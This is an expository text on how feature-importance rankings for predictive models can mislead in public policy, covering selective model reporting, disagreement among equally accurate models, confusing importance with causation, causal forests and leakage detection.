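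The range depends heavily on the class of models. If *b* and *c* could be negative, the range for *B* would have no upper limit. For example, the score 6*A* + 12*B* − 10*C* makes the same predictions as the agency's rule, but its permutation importance for *B* is 72. The range comes from a sample of cases, so Fisher and colleagues derive probabilistic bounds for the range in the population.

They applied the method to criminal records from Broward County, Florida, to study how much models that predict reoffending rely on sex and race. They suggest that the range of reliance among accurate models in a class can also help outsiders learn about a proprietary model, even though they cannot shuffle a column in it themselves. If the proprietary model belongs to the class and predicts well enough, its reliance on race must lie within the range. If even the lowest value were high, every accurate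 model in the class would rely heavily on race. If the range ran from near zero to a high value, outsiders could not tell from the records alone whether the proprietary model relied on race.

The inference fails if the secret model is outside the class. A commercial score may use interview answers that the public records lack, or may predict less accurately than the tolerance requires. An auditor would need some evidence about the score's inputs and accuracy before using the range as a limit.

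### Choosing a model for its explanation

*X-Hacking* (Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) describes an analyst who trains many defensible models and reports the one whose importance list supports the desired conclusion. This is similar to p-hacking, in which a researcher tries many analyses and reports only those with a statistically significant result. Each number the analyst reports can be correct, but leaving out the other models deceives readers.

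Sharma and colleagues tested how much choice ordinary software offers, using 23 public datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. They trained a random forest with default settings on each dataset and noted the feature with the highest mean absolute SHAP value. They then ran the AutoML program auto-sklearn for one hour per dataset, optimising only accuracy, and checked whether that feature still ranked among the top three features in the models that outperformed the forest.

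For about a third of the datasets, the feature stayed in the top three in every more accurate model the search found. For a similar share, it dropped out of the top three in almost every more accurate model. Whether an analyst can move the feature out of the top three by choosing another model therefore depends strongly on the data.

A ranking can also stay stable across models that disagree on whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction. In a dataset on cardiac disease, the three leading features changed little in importance, and height was among the important features. Some models that outperformed the forest associated greater height with lower predicted risk, while others, like the forest, showed either the opposite association or no linear one. An analyst could publish a model from the first group as evidence that being tall protects against cardiac disease.

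The models in the experiment could differ in accuracy, because any model that beat an untuned forest qualified, whatever the margin. A much better model may rank features differently because it has learned a pattern that the forest did not. Sharma and colleagues also estimated SHAP values from only 50 background rows and 100 test cases, so sampling noise could have moved some features into or out of the top three.

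An analyst can also search specifically for a model that produces the explanation they want. Sharma and colleagues present no evidence that anyone has done this in published work. But an analyst can report selectively without being dishonest. Many of the data scientists surveyed by Krishna and colleagues preferred explanations that matched their intuition, and an analyst who reruns a search until the feature ranking looks sensible applies the same preference when choosing a model.

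Sharma and colleagues trace the vulnerability to redundancy among features. In their simulations, credit could move between two features with overlapping information without loss of accuracy, and the effect weakened as the features became noisier. They add that if all features are independent, nobody can change the SHAP values without changing the accuracy.

Two equally accurate models can rank independent features in opposite orders when accuracy means the share of correct yes-or-no answers. Suppose that the 5% of households with a past overpayment lose their homes and nobody else does. One model gives a risk of 0.1 + 0.6*A* + 0.2*B*, where *A* is 1 for a past overpayment and *B* is 1 for living alone, and another gives 0.1 + 0.6*A*. With a cut-off of 0.5, both classify every household correctly. In the first model, the mean absolute SHAP value is 0.10 for living alone and 0.057 for a past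 overpayment, so living alone ranks first. In the second, living alone scores 0 and ranks second. A loss function that scores the predicted probabilities would give the two models different results.

Sharma and colleagues suggest several defences. A reviewer with the raw data can run a separate AutoML search and plot a histogram of one feature's importance scores across the resulting models. A published score far out in the tail would be consistent with selective reporting, though it could also come from an unusual but legitimate choice that the reviewer's search did not cover. The reviewer can also compare the code with the method described in the report. Analysts can register a plan for choosing the model before they see any results, but Sharma and colleagues caution that the plan must be detailed enough to cover the range of models and settings in the search. A plan that specifies only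 the use of AutoML would leave nearly every choice open.

### A comparison of two AutoML packages

If some software produces good models that agree with each other, its users have less opportunity to choose among explanations. Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, compared AutoGluon with H2O on 28 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. Both packages had two hours for each of four splits of the data. The researchers collected the models whose score was close to the best one and computed

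XHack = 1 − max share

where the share is the fraction of good models that rank a given feature among their top *k*, and the maximum is over all features. If the most widely shared feature is in the top *k* of 40% of the good models, the score is 0.60.

When accuracy was measured by AUC, AutoGluon's scores were close to zero for most datasets at small tolerances. H2O's scores were much higher and more varied, and the difference persisted as the tolerance increased. Woźnica and colleagues describe the difference in words and a chart, and conclude that H2O users face a considerably higher risk of selective reporting.

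That conclusion depends on what a low score means. Woźnica and colleagues write that no manipulation of the account is possible at a score of zero without sacrificing performance, but the score guarantees agreement on only one feature. Suppose the agency has four good models and *k* is 3:

| Good model | Top three features |
|---|---|
| 1 | Arrears, income, claimant's age |
| 2 | Arrears, address changes, household size |
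| 3 | Income, arrears, number of children |
| 4 | Address changes, household size, arrears |

Arrears are in every model's top three, so the score is 0. But an agency that did not want to discuss age could publish the list for any model except the first. It could also choose whether to present arrears as the main factor or the third.

The top of the scale is also misleading, because the maximum score depends on the number of features. Each model has *k* of the *p* features in its top *k*, so the average share of models that include a given feature is *k*/*p*, and the highest share cannot be lower than that. With ten features and *k* = 3, the highest share is at least 0.30, so the score cannot exceed 0.70. Datasets with few features therefore tend to look safer than datasets with many, even if their models choose features at random.

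The packages also computed importance differently. For AutoGluon, the researchers used permutation importance for all models. For H2O, they used the package's own importance scores for most models, separately computed permutation importance for stacked ensembles, and scores based on the network's weights for neural networks. Two H2O models could rely on the same features and still have different rankings because the measures differed, which would raise H2O's score but not AutoGluon's.

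As the tolerance widened from 1% to 15%, neural networks rose from 12.4% to 29.9% of H2O's good models, so a growing share of the set used the weight-based measure. Some of the rise in H2O's score could therefore come from mixing measures. H2O also divides some features into bins, and the researchers gave each feature the rank of its highest-ranking bin, which favours features with many bins.

AutoGluon also produced larger sets of models than H2O, which the researchers capped at 20 models per run because of memory errors. Many of AutoGluon's models made similar predictions. Near-copies of a model tend to share its leading features, which pushes the score towards zero. For example, ten near-identical models that all rank arrears highly and one that does not can give a score of 1/11, or 0.09. If the software had kept only one of the ten, the score could be 0.50.

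Woźnica and colleagues acknowledge both the inconsistent measures and the cap. Their results on predictions provide some independent evidence that H2O's near-tied models differ more from each other, because they compared predictions in the same way for both packages. H2O's models disagreed more often about individual cases at every tolerance, even though its sets were smaller. The models therefore probably differ more, but the experiment cannot show how much more their explanations differ. An agency choosing between the packages would learn more by applying one importance measure to near-tied models built from its own data.

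### Model family and random seed

Accurate models can rank features differently because they belong to different families, such as decision trees and linear models, or because of chance in their training. The preprint *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement to the model family.

The experiment used 24 datasets and five types of model: three kinds of boosted trees, a random forest and a logistic regression. For each test case on which all five models gave the same yes-or-no answer, Thackshanaramana computed every model's SHAP values and the rank correlation between those values for each of the ten pairs of models. Each of the resulting 93,510 comparisons concerns a single case, so they compare local attributions and not global rankings.

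In 35.4% of the comparisons, the rank correlation was below 0.5. The average correlation was 0.676 between two tree models and 0.415 between a tree model and the logistic regression. The two models' top three features differed by at least one in 76.8% of comparisons, and in 8.0% they shared none. The results varied widely between datasets, with correlations below 0.5 in 12.3% of comparisons on a four-feature banknote dataset and 61.4% on an 856-feature text dataset.

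Differences in feature rankings could mislead an auditor. In a census dataset on income, boosted trees consistently ranked marital status, relationship and occupation highest, while logistic regression ranked education, sex and age highest. An auditor checking for sex discrimination would see a warning sign only in the logistic regression ranking, even though both models made the same predictions for the people concerned.

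The models that the preprint calls prediction-equivalent agreed only on which side of the cut-off each case fell. One model might give a household a risk of 0.52 and another 0.95, and explanations of such different numbers should not be identical. The models also differed in accuracy, averaging 79.2% for logistic regression and between 81.8% and 82.7% for the tree models.

Another problem with the comparison between families is that Thackshanaramana used different versions of SHAP, explaining the tree models with an algorithm designed for trees and the logistic regression with the general-purpose Kernel SHAP. The two can treat absent features differently, which alone can change a ranking, as it did for the duplicate column in the agency's table. When Thackshanaramana instead applied LIME to all the models on five of the datasets, the difference in average correlation fell from 0.261 to 0.078.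 Thackshanaramana attributes the fall to LIME's local linear approximations, which make different models look more alike. But much of the original difference could also have come from using two versions of SHAP.

To rule out chance, Thackshanaramana trained pairs of boosted-tree models on identical data with different random seeds. Their rankings had a correlation of exactly 1.000 on 20 datasets, probably because the seed changed nothing. The models used default settings, and boosted trees that don't sample rows or columns at random come out the same whatever the seed, as they did when Caraker and colleagues switched sampling off. The result therefore probably doesn't support the conclusion Thackshanaramana draws in the preprint, that chance in training explains none of the disagreement.

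The preprint's results for neural networks show that chance can affect feature importance. Pairs of neural networks had an average correlation of only 0.552, and 34.4% of their comparisons fell below 0.5. That is not far from the 40.1% for pairs of linear and tree models in the same experiment.

Thackshanaramana also presents a theorem that the gap between model families persists even with unlimited data when features interact, and disappears when they don't. The second part fails when risk stays flat up to two months of arrears and then rises steeply. This pattern involves no interaction between features, but a tree can reproduce it and a linear formula cannot, so their explanations would still differ for some households.

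Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, used 5,964 records of medicines, tests and other health goods shipped under an American aid programme. They trained a logistic regression, three neural networks, a random forest and a boosted-tree model to predict whether a shipment went by air or by land or sea. They applied Kernel SHAP to all six models, which avoids the problem of mixed SHAP methods. They also averaged each model's global ranking over 20 rounds of retraining, so random variation in a single training run has little effect on the differences between models.

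The models' top-five lists had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.44. Two lists of five that share three features score 3/7, or 0.43. The number of features shared by a pair of lists ranged from one to five. Destination countries, such as Nigeria and Zambia, accounted for much of the importance in logistic regression and the two smaller neural networks. The quantity, weight and price of the goods were more important in the other three models.

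The complete rankings of all 47 features were much more alike, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.98, because most features hardly mattered in any of the models. An agency that reported only those correlations could claim that its models' rankings were consistent, even though an official comparing the top five features would see that they differed.

To check that the rankings described the models, Balfaqih and Arief replaced each model's five top-ranked features with their averages. This changed the predicted probabilities by 18.3 percentage points on average, compared with 4.7 points when they replaced five random features, so the models did rely on different features. But some of the disagreement may reflect differences in accuracy, which ranged from 83.3% to 86.8%. The models that emphasised quantity, weight and price were generally more accurate. The encoding also matters, because the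 table had a separate column for each of 38 countries, and a ranking that grouped them as "destination" might have looked quite different.

Retraining the same type of model on a different random split also changed its list of top features. The similarity between the top-five lists from two rounds averaged 0.80 for boosted trees and 0.76 for the random forest, but only 0.38 for one of the neural networks, which was lower than the average similarity between different models.

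In this case, the most accurate models had the most stable leading features, but an agency can't assume that this will hold for other models. Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, repeatedly split public datasets at random, retrained a wide range of models, and compared the resulting importance rankings. They found no association between the accuracy of predictions and the stability of the rankings, which were often less stable than the predictions. No method was consistently the most stable. High test accuracy is therefore not a reason to trust an importance ranking, and the agency has to check stability separately. Gan and colleagues treat stability as necessary for reliability but not sufficient.

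### Reporting a range instead of one list

An agency can report the full range of each feature's ranks without much additional software. It sets the accuracy tolerance before looking at any explanations, takes every model on the leaderboard within that tolerance, computes one importance measure for all of them with the same settings, and publishes each feature's highest and lowest rank. The line for arrears might read "1st in the model we use, 1st to 3rd in the 12 models that predict about as well". Repeating this with a second tolerance would show how much the ranges depend on the tolerance chosen.

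The search keeps only some of the good models, as Woźnica and colleagues point out, so the true range is at least as wide as the observed one. The agency knows that good models disagree if the observed range is wide, but a narrow range may occur only because the software never tried a different kind of model.

Ranges can also cover the shape of a relationship. Cavus, van Rijn and Biecek (2025), in *Beyond the Single-Best Model*, do this with partial dependence plots. They compute the curve for each of the *n* models in the Rashomon set and average them:

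average curve at *x* = (1/*n*) Σ (curve of model *k* at *x*)

The interval around the average curve comes from repeatedly drawing *n* models at random from the set, with replacement, and averaging the curves of each draw. At each value of *x*, the interval contains the middle part of these averages, for example the middle 95%.

They tried this with H2O on 35 datasets with numerical outcomes, counting a model as good if its error was at most 5% above the lowest. For each dataset, they measured coverage, the share of points at which the best model's curve lay inside the interval. They report that coverage was below 70% in most cases, and they see this as a warning against relying on a single model. Their table lists coverage for 29 of the datasets, and it was below 70% in 15 of them.

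Coverage can be low even when the best model is typical, because the interval describes uncertainty about the average curve, not the spread of the individual curves. The interval narrows as the number of models grows, roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*. With 16 good models whose curves are normally distributed around the average, the 95% interval would contain a typical model's curve only about 38% of the time. With two models, the interval runs from one curve to the other, so the best model's curve can hardly fall outside it. At least four of the five datasets with complete coverage had only two good models. Cavus and colleagues found that coverage tended to fall as the share of good models rose, with a correlation of −0.53, which the narrowing of the interval could partly explain.

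For a policy report, a plot of every good model's curve would be simpler and less likely to be misread. If the curves for arrears all rise after two months, an official can see that the threshold does not depend on the choice of model. If some rise and others fall, a flat average curve would hide the disagreement, even with a narrow interval around it.

Thackshanaramana proposes a reliability score for individual cases, which averages the rank correlations between the feature rankings of all pairs of models that give a person the same answer. Cases that scored above 0.7 with four models had an 89.2% chance of agreement with a fifth, compared with 34.1% for cases below 0.5. An agency could use such a score to decide which explanations need a warning. However, the cut-offs come from the same data as the test, and the preprint's worked example seems to contain an error. It reports a correlation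 of 0.30 between two explanations of a COMPAS prediction, but ranking the six features by their listed shares gives about 0.66, which would move the pair from substantial disagreement to moderate agreement.

### When only the deployed model matters

A range of importance values across equally accurate models is useful for a researcher's claim about the data, but not for explaining the one model the agency uses. A claimant asking about her score, an engineer looking for a fault and an auditor checking for a forbidden column all need an answer about that model, and a range would only make the answer less precise.

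The range also helps the agency decide whether to keep collecting a feature. If the lowest importance is near zero, at least one good model hardly uses the feature, and the agency can test that model before deleting the column. This works only if the agency considers related features together, as the duplicate columns showed.

Both kinds of question arise when someone challenges the agency's choice of model. Suppose the deployed model relies heavily on the claimant's age, but another model on the leaderboard predicts equally well and barely uses it. The deployed model's feature-importance ranking still correctly describes how the agency scored people, but the agency can no longer say that accuracy required it to rely on age. It needs another reason for choosing that model. It also needs one if a household falls above the cut-off under one good model and below it under another. Explaining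 how the deployed model scored the household won't show that the decision depended on which model the agency picked, because that requires a comparison with the alternatives.

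## Policy research that reads importance as cause

Policy researchers are often studying a problem such as crime, poverty or homelessness rather than explaining a deployed model. They train a model for this purpose and present its importance ranking as a list of "drivers", which implies that a government should act on the ones at the top. This treats the ranking as a measure of causal effect. Of the three things a ranking might measure, causal effect is the one that the usual importance measures do not address.

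Liu and Yu review several rankings of this kind. In one, the strongest predictors of regional crime were the shares of non-local residents and of people aged 25 to 44. In another, the strongest predictors of household wealth were night-time light, the share of 4G users and the share of public schools with drinking water. Liu and Yu describe studies like the second as predicting families' needs or circumstances and "explaining key influencing factors".

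Night-time light is plainly a sign of wealth, so nobody would put up street lamps to make households richer. Drinking water in schools sounds more like a policy, and it may do a lot of good, but both are on the list because they helped the model predict. Readers tell the two apart with their own knowledge of the world. That knowledge helps less with non-local residents, who might commit more crime, suffer more of it, or live where rents are low and crime was already high.

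### The case for ranking drivers

Liu and Yu argue that public administration has too many explanations. For example, researchers have proposed dozens of influences on how policy innovations spread, while practitioners may want to know the few that matter most. Liu and Yu suggest two ways to find the "optimal explanation". One is to build a separate model for each theory and see which predicts best, as researchers have done with theories of civil war. The other is to put all the competing factors into one model and rank them by importance, as researchers have done with voter turnout.

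They recommend ranking features by SHAP values or permutation importance, because tree-based scores are biased. To show the shape of each relationship, they prefer accumulated local effects plots to partial dependence plots, because the former handle correlated features better. They also want researchers to choose features for theoretical or causal reasons, not because the data happen to be available.

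Liu and Yu's strongest argument is that accurate predictions of cases the model has not seen are harder to fake than statistically significant coefficients. Much quantitative research in the field judges a relationship by the significance of a coefficient, and a researcher can search for a significant result. Liu and Yu therefore treat predictability as a necessary but not sufficient condition for a causal relationship, and say that causal methods are still needed to establish one.

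That caution is right, but it weakens the case for using importance to choose an optimal explanation. A factor can also be a cause without helping a model predict. If every household in the table receives the same national rate of housing benefit, the rate cannot help predict who loses a home, yet raising it might prevent many losses. A causal claim about the rate should predict what happens after somebody changes it, and held-out households from the same year cannot be used to test that prediction.

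In *Explainable and transparent artificial intelligence for public policymaking*, Papadakis, Christou and colleagues (2024) make the more practical argument that machine learning can help officials improve policies by finding associations they would miss in large datasets, such as patterns in how citizens behave after particular events. Because officials must understand their decisions and explain them to citizens, Papadakis and colleagues prefer QARMA, software that produces readable rules, to black-box models. They warn that specialists still disagree about what makes a good explanation, and that social media data under-represent elderly and low-income people.

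A readable rule is still an association. "If arrears exceed two months and the landlord is private, the household usually loses its home" could be accurate and easy to check, but an official still would not know whether a grant would help. *Machine learning in public policy*, a report on interpretability, warns about wrongly interpreted algorithms but also recommends interpretable machine learning to "predict policy impacts". An impact is a causal effect, and making a predictive model easier to read does not show that its associations are causal.

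### Arrears and hidden hardship

Arrears can top a list as a proxy for something like job loss, and a small model puts numbers on how far that can mislead. Suppose *Y* measures a household's housing insecurity a year from now, with higher values being worse. Hidden hardship *H*, such as illness or irregular work, raises *Y* and also leads to rent arrears *X*. The agency's table has no column for *H*. It does have one for *D*, the delay in paying the household's benefit, which is the agency's own doing and has nothing to do with hardship. All variables are measured from their averages, and the world works like this:

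*Y* = *H* + 0.5*D* + noise

*X* = *H* + noise

*H* and *D* each have a variance of 1. The noise in *Y* has a variance of 0.75, so everything in *Y* other than hardship has a variance of 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The noise in *X* has a variance of 0.25.

The variance of *Y* is then 2 and the variance of *X* is 1.25. They have only *H* in common, so their covariance is 1. The share of the variance of *Y* that arrears predict on their own is

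covariance² / (variance of *X* × variance of *Y*) = 1² / (1.25 × 2) = 0.40

For delays, the same calculation gives 0.5² / (1 × 2) = 0.125. The best linear prediction from both columns is 0.8*X* + 0.5*D*.

| | Arrears (*X*) | Benefit delay (*D*) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance predicted alone | 40% | 12.5% |
| Permutation importance | 1.60 | 0.50 |
| Drop-column importance | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Change in *Y* if the agency lowers the feature by 1 | 0 | −0.50 |

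Arrears rank first on every measure of importance. But arrears (*X*) do not appear in the equation for insecurity (*Y*), so paying them off would not reduce insecurity, while paying benefit sooner would. Choosing between theories by their predictive accuracy, as Liu and Yu suggest, would also favour the arrears theory, by 40% to 12.5%.

Suppose a household's arrears are 2 units above average. Its expected hardship is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and the model correctly predicts that its insecurity will be 1.6 above average. The agency then pays off enough debt to bring the household's arrears down to average. The model's prediction falls to 0, but the household's expected insecurity is still 1.6. Testing the model on more households whose arrears nobody had altered would not have revealed the problem.

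Adding columns helps only to the extent that they measure hardship. If the agency could measure *H* exactly, the weight on arrears would drop to 0. Suppose it instead adds a column from bank records that measures hardship with the same amount of independent noise as arrears do. Each column then gets a weight of 0.44, so arrears still get credit for an effect they do not have. The permutation importance of arrears falls from 1.60 to 0.49, just below the 0.50 for delays, so the top two features on the original list swap places although nothing about housing has changed.

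### Similar predictions from different variables

The example gave the researcher the best possible weights. With real data, even the choice of variables can depend on the sample. Mullainathan and Spiess (2017), in *Machine Learning*, demonstrated this with house prices. They divided housing data into subsamples and fitted a LASSO regression to each. LASSO chooses the coefficients β that minimise

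squared prediction error + λ × (sum of the absolute values of β)

LASSO's penalty λ pushes many coefficients to exactly zero, so the method appears to select the variables that matter. LASSO predicted about equally well across the subsamples, but it selected different variables. When two features overlap, such as the number of rooms and the floor area, LASSO may keep only one, and which one it keeps can depend on the sample.

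Drawing a different sample here produces the same disagreement seen earlier among equally accurate models. Mullainathan and Spiess conclude that machine learning "solves a different problem" from the one economists usually face. Its methods aim to predict accurately, whereas much economic research aims to estimate coefficients.

Prediction methods may also discard a variable with a large effect. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, imagine a regression that estimates one coefficient as 1 ± 0.001 and another as 4 ± 10. To predict well, an analyst might shrink the second towards zero, because using the noisy estimate would add more error than it removed. The true effect could still be 4 or more. A feature can therefore rank low on an importance list because the data are too limited to estimate its effect precisely, which is a poor reason for a government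 to ignore it.

### Umbrellas and rain dances

Kleinberg and colleagues argue that some policy decisions need only a prediction, so policymakers need not avoid predictive models. Someone who sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella needs to know only the chance of rain, while an official considering a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether dancing causes rain.

They separate the two with a derivative. Let *a* be the action, *Y* the outcome and π the payoff, which depends on both. The gain from a little more of the action is

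dπ/d*a* = ∂π/∂*a* + (∂π/∂*Y*) × (∂*Y*/∂*a*)

The first term is the direct value of the action, which depends on *Y*, so estimating it requires a prediction. An umbrella, for example, is worth carrying only if it rains. The second term contains ∂*Y*/∂*a*, the effect of the action on the outcome, so estimating it requires causal inference. This term is zero for an umbrella, which does not affect the rain. For a rain dance, the first term is zero because the dance has no value apart from any rain it brings.

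Their real example is hip and knee replacement under Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. Patients need months to recover, so the operation is futile for someone who dies soon afterwards. Kleinberg and colleagues fitted a LASSO model to 65,395 patients, using 3,305 variables from earlier insurance claims, and tested it on 32,695 others. Of all the patients, 4.2% died between one and twelve months after surgery. Among the 1% with the highest predicted risk, the paper's table puts the figure at 43.5%. (The text says 56%, but only the lower figure fits its statement that this group accounts for about a tenth of the futile operations.)

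In "Prediction Policy Problems", Kleinberg and colleagues estimate that giving the joint replacements of the 10% of patients at highest predicted risk of death to other eligible patients would avoid about 10,500 futile procedures a year. This doesn't require knowing why a patient is likely to die. To keep the problem close to pure prediction, they left out deaths in the first month, which the surgery itself might have caused. They also checked whether the riskiest patients might have had the most to gain, and found no sign of this in the patients' records of visits and treatment for joint pain.

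The housing agency faces both prediction problems and causal ones. To decide how many emergency rooms to reserve for next winter, it needs only a prediction, since the reservation does not change how many households lose their homes. To decide whether to pay off arrears, it needs evidence that doing so prevents households from losing their homes. Deciding which households advisers should call requires both. Risk scores identify the households most likely to lose their homes, but a call is worth making only if it changes what happens. If a call would cut one household's risk from 80% to 78% and another's from 40% to 20%, the risk ranking puts the first household ahead even though the call would help the second more.

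In *Bridging the gap*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues (2024) argue that public bodies should judge models by whether they improve decisions, not by predictive accuracy alone. They consider an employment office assigning job seekers to support programmes. Its records already reflect the effects of earlier programmes, which makes them harder to learn from. Housing data could have the same problem. If advisers have always called households with large arrears, and the calls worked, arrears will look less dangerous in the data than they would be without the calls. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues point to methods that estimate what would happen with and without an intervention, or that learn directly who should receive it.

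### Forests that estimate who benefits

A causal forest is one such method. It adapts the random forest to estimate how much a programme changes the outcome for people with given characteristics. Let *W* be 1 for a person who took part and 0 for one who did not. The software first fits two ordinary predictive models: *m*(*x*), the expected outcome for someone with characteristics *x*, and *e*(*x*), the chance that such a person takes part. It then looks for an effect τ(*x*) that minimises

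Σ [(*Y*ᵢ − *m*(*x*ᵢ)) − (*W*ᵢ − *e*(*x*ᵢ)) τ(*x*ᵢ)]²

Suppose a person had a 30% chance of taking part and took part, so the second bracket is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. If their outcome was 1.4 above the prediction, an effect of 1.4 / 0.7 = 2 would explain the difference exactly. One person's result is mostly noise, so the forest averages over people who are similar in ways that matter for the effect.

The importance scores of a causal forest rank features by how much the estimated effect varies with each one. This is closer to what a policymaker wants, but it is easy to misread. If a call lowers every household's insecurity by 3 points, no feature has any true importance, even though the programme works very well. If a call lowers insecurity by 3 points for private tenants and 1 point for everyone else, private renting should rank first, and arrears may score zero however well they predict insecurity.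 The agency could use this ranking to decide whom to call first, but not to conclude that moving a household out of private renting would make it more secure.

Ordinary permutation importance can't be used here because it requires calculating the error in each predicted effect, and the true effects are unknown, since nobody can observe the same person both with and without the programme. A widely used R package, grf, instead counts how often the trees split on each variable, giving more weight to splits near the top. This measure is crude, according to the package's own documentation. Drop-column versions measure how much of the variation in effects is lost when a variable is removed and the forest is retrained, but retraining large forests takes a great deal of computing.

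A causal forest fitted to 7,874 people in HILDA, an Australian household survey, estimated that a bachelor's degree raised income by $20,455 on average, compared with finishing only high school, with a standard error of $2,001. Ten of the 33 background features accounted for 76% of the weighted splits. Age ranked first by SHAP values, with younger people estimated to gain less from a degree. They may gain less because the benefits of a degree take years to appear in someone's pay, or because degrees are now so common that they bring less of an advantage. The ranking is consistent with both explanations, but a government deciding how many university places to fund would draw different conclusions from each.

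The developers of grf have questioned whether SHAP suits causal forests, because the forest supplies weights for an average and does not predict effects directly. When the analysts replaced the forest with a simple linear summary of the effects, date of birth was the only chosen feature with a statistically significant association.

The estimated effects may also be wrong, which would make a ranking of what drives the differences between them unreliable. The method assumes that the data include everything that influences both who takes part and how they fare, so hardship that the data don't record can mislead a causal forest too. In the HILDA analysis, many people had such a low estimated chance of getting a degree that the data contained no comparable graduates. The analysts also shuffled incomes at random, which should have removed any effect. The average effect became statistically indistinguishable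 from zero, but the individual estimates still followed a pattern, which may indicate a problem with the adjustment.

Officials can still use a high importance score to decide what to investigate. For example, a causal forest fitted to data from a vaccination campaign with leaflets in several languages might split heavily on the language people speak at home. Suppose further analysis shows that the campaign worked for everyone except Vietnamese speakers. A poor translation would explain that, and officials can check by having a Vietnamese speaker read the leaflet.

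### From a ranking to a causal study

Rankings from ordinary predictive models can be useful in the same way. Liu and Yu argue that flexible models can suggest hypotheses that researchers would not have thought of, such as thresholds, interactions, or patterns specific to one department. A model that shows risk rising steeply after two months of arrears gives the housing agency a good reason to ask what happens at two months, but the agency needs a different kind of study to find the answer.

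The most direct test is a randomized trial. In the hardship example, the predictive model implies that lowering arrears by 1 unit should reduce insecurity by 0.8. The agency could choose 400 households, give 200 of them at random a grant that lowers arrears by 1 unit, and compare the two groups a year later. If insecurity has a variance of 2 in each group, the standard error of the difference is √(2/200 + 2/200) = 0.14. A true effect of 0.8 would be nearly six standard errors from zero, so the agency could easily distinguish it from no effect.

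Where a trial is impossible, researchers may be able to use a rule with a cut-off instead. Athey and Imbens (2017), in *The State of Applied Econometrics*, illustrate this with 70,831 third-grade pupils in Chicago, where those who scored below a threshold in reading or mathematics had to attend summer school. Pupils just below the threshold should be much like those just above it, so researchers can credit a jump in later scores at that point to summer school. The estimated gain in mathematics was 0.18 standard deviations. A cruder comparison of average scores near the threshold, which didn't allow for weaker pupils' tendency to go on scoring lower, gave −0.15 and would have led an analyst to conclude that summer school does harm.

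The housing agency already has such a cut-off, at the 200th household on its monthly list. Comparing households just above and just below it over several years would estimate the effect of a call on households near that level of risk. The comparison would not show the effect of grants for arrears, or of calls to households much further up the list.

A researcher who publishes a ranking can make this next step easier by writing that arrears "predict" insecurity, listing likely common causes missing from the table, and saying which intervention a later study should test. The candidates for that study should not all come from the top of the list. In the hardship example, the feature worth changing ranked second, and the national benefit rate could not have appeared on the list because it is the same for every household.

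## Studies of officials and analysts who use the explanations

Developers, managers and caseworkers also use feature scores in their everyday work with a model. Researchers have studied whether these people like the explanations, and whether the explanations help them understand the model and make better decisions. The answers to these questions can differ. In a controlled experiment with professional fraud reviewers, explanations raised the reviewers' confidence and slowed them down, but did not measurably improve their decisions.

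### Who needs an explanation, and for what

Amarasinghe and colleagues identify five uses for explanations in public policy. The table's last column compares each use with what feature scores can provide.

| Use | Who needs it | What they need to know | What feature scores offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding faults in a model | Developers | Which patterns the model has learned | A global ranking can reveal a suspicious feature |
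| Deciding whether to adopt a model | Policymakers and regulators | What raises and lowers scores in general | A global ranking names the features but not their direction |
| Deciding whether to act on a score | Caseworkers | Whether this prediction is unreliable | Local attributions can help someone who knows the case |
| Choosing an intervention | Caseworkers | Which problems put this person at risk | Local attributions offer clues but do not identify causes |
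| Recourse | The person affected | Whether the data are wrong, and what would change the decision | Local attributions can expose a wrong entry |

The third use could bring large gains. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe a model that flags homes for lead hazards. Only 5% of homes have a hazard, so a model that is right about 30% of the homes it flags is much better than random inspection, but 70 of every 100 flagged homes still have no hazard. If explanations helped inspectors rule out half of those 70 without losing any of the other 30, their success rate would rise to 46%.

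Amarasinghe and colleagues illustrate the fourth use with a police officer whom a model flags as likely to be involved in misconduct or unjustified force. The explanation points to the officer's many recent dispatches to high-stress situations, so the department might assign the officer calmer duties. They acknowledge that such explanations are not truly causal and want people who know the work to judge which interventions make sense.

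A claimant seeking recourse could use local attributions to discover that the agency had recorded five changes of address when she had moved only twice. The agency would have to rerun the model with the correct number to tell her how much the correction would lower her score.

### Finding a feature that leaks the outcome

Feature scores are most clearly useful for finding leakage, which occurs when developers train a model on information it won't have when making real predictions. In the police example, the department decides whether an incident was unjustified long after it happened. If the training data include the final status of each case, that status will look extremely predictive.

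The housing agency could make the same mistake. Suppose it exports its records in January 2026 to train a model on households as they stood in January 2025. One column shows whether the agency has ever paid to store the household's furniture, which it usually does after an eviction. Of 1,000 households, 50 lost their homes during the year, and 45 of those have a storage payment on record, as do 5 of the other 950. A model that predicts that exactly the households with a storage payment will lose their homes is wrong about 10 households, or 1%. Shuffling that column raises the error rate to 9.5%, while shuffling any other column makes no difference.

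A caseworker who saw "storage payment" at the top of the list would probably spot the problem at once. Testing would not reveal it, even if the agency split the data by date, because the test rows come from the same export and contain the same late entries. Once in use, the model would miss almost everyone it was meant to find, since few households have a storage payment before they lose their homes.

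This use avoids most of the problems with rankings described so far. It requires only a measure of model reliance, and a leaking feature often ranks first by such a wide margin that the choice of measure matters little. Anyone with access to the records can then check when staff made the entry. But the ranking can still fail to expose a leak if the table also contains the date of the storage payment, because drop-column importance then gives both columns a score near zero, as it did for the duplicate columns. Officials may also miss a leak in a feature they expected to rank first. For example, if the agency's software overwrites the arrears balance every month, the arrears column includes debts that built up after January 2025.

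Amarasinghe and colleagues write that developers often find errors of this kind by looking at explanations, but they do not measure how often developers miss them. Research on data scientists gives some reason for concern. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied how data scientists use two tools to uncover common problems, observing 11 data scientists and surveying 197. The tools were SHAP and one that builds generalized additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature so that people can read the models directly. According to a summary by Jude (2020), the results indicated that data scientists tend to over-trust these tools.

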